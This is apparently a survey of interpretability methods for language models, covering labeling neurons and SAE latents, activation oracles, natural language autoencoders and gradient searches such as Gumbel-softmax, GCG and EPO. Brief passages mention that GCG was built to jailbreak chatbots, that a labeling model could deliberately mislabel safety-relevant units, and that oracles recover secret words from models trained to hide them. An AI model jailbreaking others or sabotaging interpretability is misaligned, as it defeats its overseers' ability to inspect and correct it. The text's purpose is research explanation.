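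Later work supports replacing words with plausible ones. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared several ways to remove important words from a text. For an instruction-trained version of the language model Gemma, erasing the words, replacing them with a neutral mask token or hiding them from attention often produced inputs unlike those the model normally receives, but replacements written by a separate editing model did not.

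Plausible replacements may preserve what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to days of the week, replacing "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" will not lower its activation, so "Tuesday" will look unimportant. A researcher needs some replacements that keep the suspected trigger and others that remove it.

### The same neuron in four corpora

The choice of corpus can change what a unit appears to respond to. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most activated a neuron in each of four corpora, including Wikipedia and a collection of books. For neuron 221, the top sentences within each corpus seemed to share a theme, but the theme differed from corpus to corpus. A researcher who had only one of the corpora could have labeled the neuron confidently, with no reason to doubt the label.

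Directions that combine several neurons produced the same illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the fact that each corpus covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

These causes can work together. If every sentence were a point on a map, with similar sentences close together, a unit's activation might increase towards the east. The easternmost sentences might then all be about baking in a corpus of recipes, and about elections in a corpus of news reports. Each set would look coherent because nearby sentences are similar, even though the unit represents neither topic.

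The obvious remedy is to use several corpora. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checked that the top prompts for each neuron it studied came from at least two parts of the Pile, which contains many kinds of text. A theme that appears in both code and news is less likely to be an accident of one corpus. The paper also chose neurons that raise the score of a particular next token, on the expectation that they behave more consistently than others. It did not examine these neurons below their highest activations.

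Sampling passages at several levels of activation shows some of what the top passages miss. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." Almost everything that raised its activation above 5 was such a phrase, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. The top passages would support the label "phrases that introduce examples", and only weaker passages would show at what activation the label stops being accurate. Top examples had the same weakness for image units when people had to judge photographs with slightly less extreme activations.

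Even a varied sample contains only text that someone has written. The same neuron responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple". Thompson and colleagues found this with their search algorithm, but a scan would find it only in a very large corpus.

### Labels written by a language model

People cannot read passages for hundreds of thousands of units, so in 2023 a team at OpenAI gave the job to GPT-4. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used three steps for each neuron:

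1. GPT-4 received passages as a list of tokens, each with the neuron's activation beside it, and wrote a short explanation of what activates the neuron.
2. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and a passage, and predicted the activation on each token. The researchers call this simulation.
3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Correlation measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the actual activations, regardless of scale. If the actual activations on three tokens are 0, 6 and 0, predictions of 0, 9 and 0 have a perfect correlation of 1.

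OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the explanation accounted for most of what strongly activates the neuron, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of counterexamples, saw the neuron's activations on them, and revised its explanation.

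The score measures only how well a label fits a unit's activation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the same label would fit either role. Other researchers instead label a unit by its effect on the output.

### Why a high score can hide a wrong label

The 300 labels that Huang and colleagues tested had many errors, though all had scored at least 0.8. The scores did not reflect these errors because OpenAI based each one on five passages with top activations and five picked at random.

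Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. The score can reveal this only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If 0.1% of passages in the corpus contain it, the probability of that is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

So in about 99.5% of cases, the wrong label can get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues' test avoids this because it starts from the label. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 matching words or phrases and put each one in a sentence. About half of the sentences for the wrong label would contain "2001", so the mistake would be obvious.

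One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries but did in one about the Declaration of Independence. Among the 300 labels, a higher score from OpenAI's method did not indicate a better label, since the correlation between those scores and Huang and colleagues' combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1. OpenAI's scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, which left them little room to vary, but the result is still poor for labels that were supposed to be the best.

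The labels can also be too vague to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, only pizza ingredients, or both. They suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better than English for explanations.

### Scoring the labels of SAE latents

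SAEs produce far more units than a network has neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* estimates that the largest open models of its time could easily have hundreds of millions of these units, so simulation would take too much compute. It introduces two tests that need less compute, in which a language model makes a yes-or-no judgement from the label.

In detection, the model is given whole passages and has to pick out the ones in which the latent activates. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model has to decide whether the latent activates on them. Fuzzing therefore tests whether a label identifies the right words, while a label can do well on detection by identifying the right topic. Fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores.

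Researchers often report the results as an AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

The results of both tests depend on how the incorrect cases are chosen. If they come from random text, the labels "forever" and "lasting or eternal states" may score equally well, and only near misses such as "an eternal flame" could distinguish the two labels.

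### Finding a label by gradient descent

The usual methods use a language model to generate the label. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* finds the label by optimisation and uses a language model only to judge candidates. The model is given a sentence, one token from it and a candidate label, and classifies whether the token is an example of the concept the label names.

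The candidate begins as a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary. If v holds one adjustable number per token and the columns of E are the token embeddings, the judge receives

p = softmax(v), e = Ep

where softmax turns the numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Gradient descent then changes v to reduce

L = L_acc + λ₁L_ent + λ₂L_kl

L_acc is high when the judge's answers do not match where the feature is active. L_ent is the entropy of p. It is high when the blend contains many tokens, so lowering it pushes the label towards a single word. L_kl is high for tokens that would be unlikely at that place in the judge's prompt.

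The researchers tested the method on invented features, which they set to 1 on some tokens and 0 on the rest. For a feature active on names of animals, the blend settled on "animal" after about 500 steps. For one active on digits and number words, it settled on "number". For one active on Chinese text, it settled on the Chinese word for "Chinese", even though the prompt was in English.

It failed on palindromes because the judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, could not recognise them even with the correct label. For mammals, its first label was "animal". The training text contained few animals that were not mammals, so the broader label was rarely wrong. When the text included more non-mammals, it found "mamm". OpenAI's scoring had the same problem, with too few passages where an overly broad label would be wrong.

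One motive for the method is that a language model writing labels could deliberately write bad ones for units that matter to safety. But a dishonest judge could still distort the result, and so far the method produces only one-token labels for artificial features.

### Good labels from random networks

An image heatmap should change when researchers randomise the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to labels. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

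- the normal, trained model
- copies with random weights of the same average and spread as the trained ones, either with or without the trained embeddings
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random embedding every time a token appeared

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer model.

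The labels for the random networks may well be correct. A token has the same embedding each time it appears, and a random network still turns different embeddings into different activations. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that activates on a single word, and a label that names the word will score well. In the control, a token's embedding was different each time it appeared, so this was impossible.

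Another measurement supports this explanation. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, which is zero if all the activation falls on one token and grows as it spreads over more. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers respond to more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way, so most of their latents responded to one or a few tokens.

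A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. If trained and randomised versions of a model both score 0.8, the score alone cannot show what training contributed. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same procedure on a randomised copy of the model and adding a measure of how abstract the latents are. Some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but researchers have to identify them by something other than this score.

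### Models trained to describe activations

All the methods so far infer what a unit responds to from a set of texts. A language model can also be given the unit's direction and describe it in words. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* did this without training. It replaced the embedding of a rarely used token with a latent's direction and asked Gemma-2B to define that token. The definitions fit the latent about mental images well but were only partly relevant for a latent about brief remarks, and the results often depended on how strongly the direction was scaled.

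Training makes language models more reliable at describing which inputs activate a given feature. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to do this. A model described its own features better than another model did, even when the other model was more capable. The more similar two models were, the better one could describe the other's features.

Most other work in this area describes everything in a layer's activations at one or more positions, instead of a single unit. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about such activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and the method adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

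h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The fraction keeps the direction of v, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the length of h. The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then used oracles on 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle produced the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models were trained on facts about invented people. From a prompt containing only a name, oracles for three open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time.

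These results show that an oracle can report information missing from the text, but is usually wrong on hard questions. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because it never learned to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tests ways to attach a confidence to each answer. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also not reliable evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that fail to report particular concepts, and distinguishes information present in the activations from information the oracle can put into words.

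Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement with two copies of the model. One receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

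‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. Both models first learned from summaries of the text, which gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Oracle Lens, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compares with its own method, can also turn descriptions back into directions. Neuronpedia (2026) offers a public demonstration of natural language autoencoders.

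Most of the information in the descriptions seems to lie in their ordinary meaning, rather than in a code that only looks like English, which the two copies could in principle have developed. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse.

But many details in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that was not in the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the activations became easier to rebuild. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often true when they were about general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because a reader cannot check claims about what the model believes or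 intends in the same way. The same patterns may not hold for those claims.

A describer may also be guessing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that its describer starts from the same base model as the model it describes, so both have the same learned associations. A plausible description might come from those associations instead of the activation. The secret words are some evidence against this, since the oracles had never trained on activations from the secret-keeping models. For ordinary text, researchers could use a control like Heap and colleagues', giving the describer an activation from an unrelated text and checking how often its claims still seem to fit the original.

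## Generating text with gradients on blended tokens

Poerner and colleagues wanted to avoid the limits of searching a corpus for the passages that most activate a neuron. Almost everything in a corpus is grammatical, so these passages tend to be grammatical even if grammar doesn't affect the neuron. They may also show only one of the things that activate a polysemantic neuron.

They therefore tried to generate text by gradient ascent. To do so, they relaxed the input by replacing the choice of one word at each position with something that varies smoothly, then turned the result back into words.

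### Four ways to relax the input

Let f(E) be a neuron's activation when the network receives E, a list of embeddings with one for each position in the text. The simplest relaxation changes the embeddings directly:

E* = argmax f(E)

This is the method described earlier, whose optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word.

Another option is to adjust how much of each word goes into the embedding. If X holds one one-hot vector per position and M is the embedding table, then E = XM. Poerner and colleagues let the entries of X take any value:

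X* = argmax f(XM)

At the end, they took the word with the largest entry at each position, so they didn't have to search for a nearest neighbour. But the entries can become very large or negative, and a vector with −3 for "dog" is nothing like a one-hot vector. A vocabulary also usually has far more words than an embedding has numbers, so unconstrained entries can produce almost any embedding, and this version barely restricts the search. Baeumel and colleagues later searched BERT this way.

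Applying softmax to a list of scores x prevents extreme weights:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The search now changes the scores, and the network receives pM, a weighted average of real embeddings. The norm of this average can't exceed that of the longest embedding in it. But the average can mix thousands of words, which is unlike anything the network saw in training. Keeping only the word with the largest weight at the end may also change the activation a lot.

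Gumbel-softmax addresses this with a temperature τ and random noise g:

qᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The network receives the blend qM. Poerner and colleagues slowly lowered the temperature during the search, so the weight at each position started out spread over many words and ended up almost entirely on one.

Without the noise, the formula raises each weight to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares the weights. If three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the second row below.

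| Temperature | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The noise for each word is g = −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If u is 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 for these three words, then log p + g is −0.33, 0.30 and −1.80. The second word has the highest total even though its p is smaller than the first word's, so at a low temperature it gets almost all the weight. Over many draws, the three words have the highest total 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, so the search keeps trying words other than the one with the largest p.

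### How a blend can mislead the search

A blend can activate a unit that none of its words activates. Suppose each embedding is a single number e, and a unit has the activation

f(e) = ReLU(1 − |e|)

Word A has the embedding −1, word B has 1 and word C has 0.2. On their own, A and B both give an activation of 0, and C gives 0.8. An equal blend of A and B has the embedding 0 and gives an activation of 1, which is higher than any real word gives. When the temperature falls, this blend must become either A or B, and the activation drops to 0.

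A neuron that takes a weighted sum of the embedding and applies ReLU can't behave this way. Its sum for a blend is the average of its sums for the words, so the blend never activates it more than the best word does. The example needs an earlier layer to compute |e|. Most neurons in a language model have many layers before them, which could produce such effects.

The search may also be unable to get back to C. The gradient with respect to the score of word i is

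∂f/∂xᵢ = (qᵢ/τ)(hᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼhⱼ)

where hᵢ is the rate at which the activation rises with the weight of word i. Everything is multiplied by qᵢ, so once a word has almost no weight, its score hardly changes, however strongly the word would activate the unit by itself. The noise helps a little, but a word with a weight of 0.001 wins only about one draw in a thousand.

### Success on a small caption model

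Poerner and colleagues tested the four relaxations on a small recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The network was trained on 566,435 image captions. One part, the language model, predicts the next word, and the other, the visual model, predicts visual features of the scene the caption describes.

They picked 160 neurons at random from the projection layer, the last layer of each part, and compared the generated texts with the most activating phrases found by searching the captions. Gumbel-softmax produced significantly higher activations than this corpus search in both parts, while the other three relaxations were not competitive. In the hidden layers, a single neuron quickly reaches its maximum, so the researchers maximised the average activation of groups of neurons instead, and Gumbel-softmax again outperformed corpus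 search.

The table shows four of their published examples. The misspellings come from the model's vocabulary.

| Neuron | Best phrase in the captions | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| "race" (language model) | finish line at a horse (9.45) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.32) |
| "umbrella" (language model) | a woman sitting under an (13.28) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.54) |
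| "left" (language model) | a giraffe looks to its (10.64) | fest stares stares to their (13.22) |
| Neuron 315 (visual model) | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.44) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.46) |

The "race" neuron is the model's score for "race" as the next word, so its effect on the output is already known. Corpus search found only horse racing for this neuron, while the generated text also mentioned motorcycles. The generated text ends in "they", which suggests that the score rises before "race" as a verb, as in "they race", as well as before "race" as a noun, as in "a horse race".

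The generated texts also gave clues about how the network handles grammar. Texts for the visual model rarely contained words such as "a" and "and", which suggests that this part of the network ignores them. Corpus search couldn't show this, because people's captions contain such words whether or not the network responds to them. Texts for the language model sometimes had the right small words just before the predicted word, as in "under an" for "umbrella".

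In the seven published examples, the generated text activated the neuron 16% to 43% more than the best phrase from the captions. However, Poerner and colleagues assumed that text that activates a neuron more also explains it better, and didn't test whether the texts help people predict a neuron's activation. Most people would guess that neuron 315 has something to do with food, but they couldn't tell whether "fangs" matters or is an accident of the search.

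### Failure on BERT

The method was much less reliable on BERT, a far larger model. In *What does BERT dream of?*, a project of Google's PAIR research group, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated a neuron most, so the search only had to improve on a good sentence. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 while the sentence turned into gibberish. But the results were erratic, and the search could not consistently reach even its starting activation.

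Changing one word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but not every time. When the search could also change the special markers that open and close a text, it failed completely. Bäuerle and Wexler don't give a success rate, so it is hard to say how much worse the method did on BERT than on the caption model.

To find out what went wrong, they plotted, over the course of a run, the activations of both the blend and the text made of the highest-weighted token at each position. Early on, the blend could reach a high activation that the real tokens did not. The two activations converged only as the temperature fell, so a high activation early in a run is weak evidence that the final text will have one.

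In another run, the search could change only one word. Bäuerle and Wexler tried every token in that position and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. The gradient search had given "hands" a very low weight and never raised it again. It ended up choosing among the word pieces "##pile", "##gas" and "##gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. This resembles the example above, where a blend of A and B pushes out C, the best real word.

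They also examined a neuron that responded strongly to "for" in a particular sentence. The tokens with the most similar embeddings activated it far less, and none would have been among the top thirty. If the activation is high only at one exact word, the gradient elsewhere gives little indication of where that word is. The evidence for this explanation is limited, though, because even the nearest embeddings can be quite far apart, so the activation could still rise gradually between "for" and its neighbours.

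Bäuerle and Wexler suggest that the method did worse on BERT than on earlier models because BERT is complex. The choice of neurons may also matter. The caption model's projection layer was trained to predict words and visual features, so its neurons had clear roles, while training does not assign roles to the neurons inside BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler also describe the falling temperature but not the random noise. If they left the noise out, the search had less chance of returning to "hands".

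### Recovering a sentence from its activations

The same method worked better for recovering a known sentence. Bäuerle and Wexler ran a sentence through BERT and saved the activations of one whole layer. They then started from a random sentence of the same length and used gradient descent to make its activations match the saved ones. They repeated this for every layer.

Reconstruction was easier from early layers. From some later layers, the search replaced "duties", "include" and "sites" with the related words "interests", "reflect" and "venues", though it recovered a few words correctly from every layer. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) cites earlier work in which the original token also became harder to recover in deeper layers.

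Bäuerle and Wexler take this success as a sign that their approach has no major conceptual flaw. But this task is much easier than maximizing a single neuron. A BERT layer has 768 activations at every position, so most wrong words leave an error that the search can reduce. A single neuron provides only one number, and nobody knows its maximum in advance.

The search replaced "for", "and" and commas with seemingly random words even in fairly early layers. Bäuerle and Wexler attribute this to the small role these tokens play in the sentence's meaning. Work on GPT-2 points to another explanation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used free embeddings to recover ten-token texts from the last layer's activations, one position at a time. After optimising an embedding, the method ran the nearest tokens through the model and kept the first one that reproduced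 the saved activations. It also failed mostly on common function words.

Other researchers had proved that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, two different texts never produce the same activations in the last layer. The activations therefore contained the information about these words, but the search failed to find them. Słowikowski and Majewski link this failure to the embedding table, where common function words lie in crowded regions. The same may be true of BERT, so a word missing from the reconstruction may still be important to the model.

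With its standard settings, the method recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly. With twice as many steps and up to 10,000 candidate tokens to check at each position, instead of 2,000, it recovered 97.5%. But 10,000 tokens is about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so much of this success comes from trying tokens one by one. In a direct comparison, another method that checks a real token after every step recovered all 100 texts and was at least 27 times faster.

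Bäuerle and Wexler also tried shifting the saved activations at a feminine pronoun towards the masculine before reconstructing the sentence. In one reconstruction, "her" elsewhere in the sentence became "his", although they had not changed the activations at that word. As with their other experiments, the results were not fully reproducible.

### Relaxation methods since then

The failure on BERT helped turn researchers away from relaxations for this purpose. Thompson and colleagues cite it when introducing their method, which searches over real tokens, and all four methods that Cardoso and colleagues compared in 2026 use real tokens throughout. Researchers still use relaxations for related tasks, with mixed results.

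One compromise is PEZ, short for "Hard prompts made EaZy". As *BayesPrompt* (2026) describes it, PEZ keeps a set of adjustable embeddings but replaces each with the nearest real token's embedding before computing the gradient. It then applies that gradient to the adjustable embeddings. The gradient is therefore always computed at an input the model could receive, although a step along it may still not help.

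Softmax weights have done much better at recovering prompts from a model's output. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, start from the scores a model gives to every possible next token and search for the prompt that produced them. Their method, SODA, uses softmax with a fixed low temperature and no noise. In its main experiments, it adds three things to an ordinary gradient search:

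1. After every step, it multiplies all the token scores by 0.9, which pulls the weights back towards being equal.
2. Every 50 steps, it clears the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, and every 1,500 steps it starts again from random scores.
3. At every step, it runs the text made of the heaviest tokens through the model and stops if the output matches.

On random prompts of one to ten tokens, SODA recovered 79.5% exactly from a small model trained on children's stories. PEZ recovered 14.1%, and GCG, a method that swaps real tokens, recovered 11.8%. The softmax alone does not explain the difference, because SODA recovered 23.4% without the shrinking scores, the resets and a change to the optimiser, about the same as a plain search over embeddings. When only the shrinking was removed, SODA recovered 20.0%. Shrinking the scores makes it easier to return to rejected tokens, which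 may have helped the search on BERT when it lost "hands".

SODA's success also depends on having a detailed target. When Skapars and colleagues gave it 25 tokens of the model's output text instead of the scores, it recovered only 3.6% of the prompts. A single unit's activation is an even less detailed target, and a search for the highest activation has no known output to check its result against. SODA also does worse on longer prompts. It recovered 98.5% of five-token prompts but 13.6% of ten-token prompts, and none of the ten-token prompts for a model with 3 billion weights.

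Gumbel-softmax is still used for activation maximisation, but with units in image networks. In *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), BERT fills in the blanks of a sentence, which then prompts an image generator. The image goes to the network under study, and gradients from the chosen unit travel back through the generator and BERT to a list of adjustable vectors placed before the sentence. Gumbel-softmax turns BERT's scores into a choice of words while still letting gradients through.

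These gradients were often too weak for the search to work. Carnemolla and colleagues solved this by tracking the words that had activated the unit most on average and also training the adjustable vectors to make BERT predict those words. The method produces a readable prompt as well as a picture. As with other learned image priors, however, a detail in the picture may come from the generator instead of the unit, and here it may also come from BERT.

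*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) found that lowering the temperature too quickly severely harmed a system that learns to write programs, while lowering it gradually worked reliably. Removing Gumbel-softmax from one part of that system cut its success on new combinations of operations from 97% to 5%. But *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) tried Gumbel-softmax for training a model that writes prompts and generally got worse results.

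Researchers have also begun to give language models blended tokens as input. In "soft thinking", a model reasons by passing a weighted average of likely next tokens to its next step, instead of choosing one. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) trains models to do this with Gumbel noise. This work offers some evidence of how large models handle blends.

When given a blend of tokens, language models seem to mostly follow the one with the most weight. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared a model's predictions after a blend with its predictions after each of the two heaviest tokens alone. Over nearly a million steps, the predictions after the blend were usually almost the same as those after the heaviest token and very different from those after the second heaviest. When they set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the first few layers showed signs of both tokens, but the second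 faded in later layers. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) also reports that replacing a blend with its heaviest token barely changed the model's internal activations.

If this held for every blend, converting the final blend to a token would reduce activation in the later layers only slightly. But these blends consist of tokens to which the model gave high probability, and *CoTS* (2026) warns that feeding in even such blends repeatedly may make the output unstable or repetitive. Activation maximisation is riskier because it selects for blends that activate the unit more than real tokens do.

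## Generating text by searching over real tokens

Searches over blended tokens failed on BERT largely because a blend can activate a neuron that none of its tokens activates. The methods that now work best on large language models test only prompts made of real tokens, and they use the gradient only to decide which tokens to try. Their basic step is a swap, which replaces one token of the prompt.

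### Estimating the effect of a swap

Measuring all 2.6 million possible swaps in a ten-token prompt for Gemma 2 2B would take as many runs through the model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes how a method called HotFlip instead estimates the effect of every swap from one backward pass. In terms of the tokens' embeddings, this estimate, which appeared earlier as g_b − g_a, is

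f(new) − f(old) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇f

where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the current token and the candidate, ∇f is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

The formula assumes that the activation keeps changing at the same rate all the way from one token to the other. Suppose each embedding is a single number x, and the unit's activation is

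f(x) = 2x − x²/2

The current token is at 0, where the activation is 0 and the slope is 2. Two other tokens are at 1 and 4.

| Candidate | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Token at 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Token at 4 | 8 | 0 |

The estimate for the token at 4 is badly wrong because the activation stops rising at x = 2 and falls back to 0 by x = 4. A search that took the token with the highest estimate would not increase the activation. Running both candidates through the network shows that the token at 1 gives a higher activation.

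*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the estimate only to make a shortlist. It searches for words that help a model do a task, but the procedure is the same for a unit. It takes the k tokens with the highest estimates, runs the prompt with each one, and keeps the best. Making the shortlist takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, while re-scoring takes k forward passes, so with a shortlist of 100, nearly all the computation goes into re-scoring.

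Another remedy is to consider only tokens close to the current one, where the estimate is most accurate. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did this to search for tokens that make a model's predictions unusually uncertain. At each step it took the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings, measured the uncertainty for the eight with the highest estimates, and continued from the best of those. This would work less well for a unit that responds to one exact word. Bäuerle and Wexler's neuron that responds to "for" was far less active even on the nearest tokens, so a search through neighbouring tokens would have little to guide it to that word.

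### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers first developed to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, applies the shortlist to every position in the prompt. To activate a unit, it works as follows:

1. It starts from a prompt of random tokens.
2. One backward pass gives an estimate for every token at every position.
3. At each position, it shortlists the k tokens with the highest estimates.
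4. It makes a batch of new prompts, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist for that position.
5. It runs the whole batch through the model, keeps the prompt with the highest activation, and returns to step 2.

Cardoso and colleagues tested a version on Gemma 2 2B with k set to 512 and 32 prompts in each batch. For ten tokens, the shortlists contain 5,120 swaps, about 0.2% of all possible swaps, and the search measures only 32 of these before it moves on. Chance therefore strongly influences where the search goes.

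The search can also get stuck, because it changes one token at a time and always keeps the best result. Suppose a unit responds to a word made up of two tokens. If neither token raises the activation on its own, the search can miss the combination that does.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Nothing in GCG favours text that a person could read. Its prompts usually mix languages, punctuation and pieces of words. Thompson and colleagues extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which looks for prompts that are both fluent and strongly activating. For a prompt t, EPO maximises

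L(t) = f(t) − λH(t)

H(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here f(t) is the unit's activation, n is the number of tokens, and H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is lower for more fluent text. The weight λ sets how much fluency counts. GCG is the special case with λ = 0 and a single prompt.

The highest-scoring prompt depends on λ. The table shows three prompts that EPO found for a neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, with their scores for three values of λ. The cross-entropies are calculated from the perplexities that Thompson and colleagues report.

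| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STV is the best format on TV, the radio and | 0.13 | 3.41 | −0.21 | −3.28 | **−33.9** |
| Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 3.03 | 4.54 | 2.58 | **−1.51** | −42.4 |
| UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA | 3.62 | 8.97 | **2.72** | −5.35 | −86.1 |

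The prompt in the middle row produces over 80% of the activation of the last one and is much easier to read. But the best value of λ differs from unit to unit, and nobody knows it in advance. EPO therefore keeps a population of eight prompts, each scored with a different λ between 0.1 and 10. This produces prompts ranging from fluent to strongly activating, and the researcher chooses among them afterwards.

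At each step, EPO makes 32 variants of every prompt in the population, using the same kind of swap as GCG but with the fluency term included in the gradient. It then measures all 256 variants and picks the best one for each λ. The same variant may take several of the eight places. Thompson and colleagues found that requiring eight different prompts worked substantially worse.

EPO restarts every 30 steps to escape dead ends. It draws a λ at random, keeps the prompt that scores best with that λ, and discards the others. The results are worse immediately after a restart but typically much better ten steps later. A full run of 300 steps measures about 77,000 prompts and took around 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

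Restarts do not solve the problem of replacing words made of two tokens. The fluency term makes this problem worse because replacing just one of the tokens produces a non-word, so fluency drops sharply even if replacing both would have improved fluency and activation. Thompson and colleagues suggest allowing insertions and deletions, and later versions of EPO do this.

The language model that scores fluency can be different from the model under study, as long as both use the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that using larger models to score fluency led to prompts that people understood better. They used Pythia-12B for both roles in their experiments.

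### The "example" neuron

The neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" shows what a search can add to a corpus scan. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on this neuron 60 times, each time starting from a different random 12-token prompt. The table shows the ends of some of the prompts EPO found.

| End of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
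| (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| for EX'd example | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| example f.ie. | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| (* ejemplo | 9.66 | 7.64 |
| (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |

For comparison, 12-token pieces of the Pile have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as similar to ordinary text. Misspellings such as "exampl" show that the neuron does not depend on one exact token, and "ejemplo", the Spanish word for "example", shows that it is not limited to English.

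Thompson and colleagues also conclude from odd combinations such as "example f.ie." that the neuron responds to several phrases, and more strongly when more than one is present. The prompts in the table are weak evidence for this, because the one with the highest activation ends in an ordinary phrase and the prompts also differ in all their other words. A better test would compare the activations for "for example" and "ie for example" after the same opening words.

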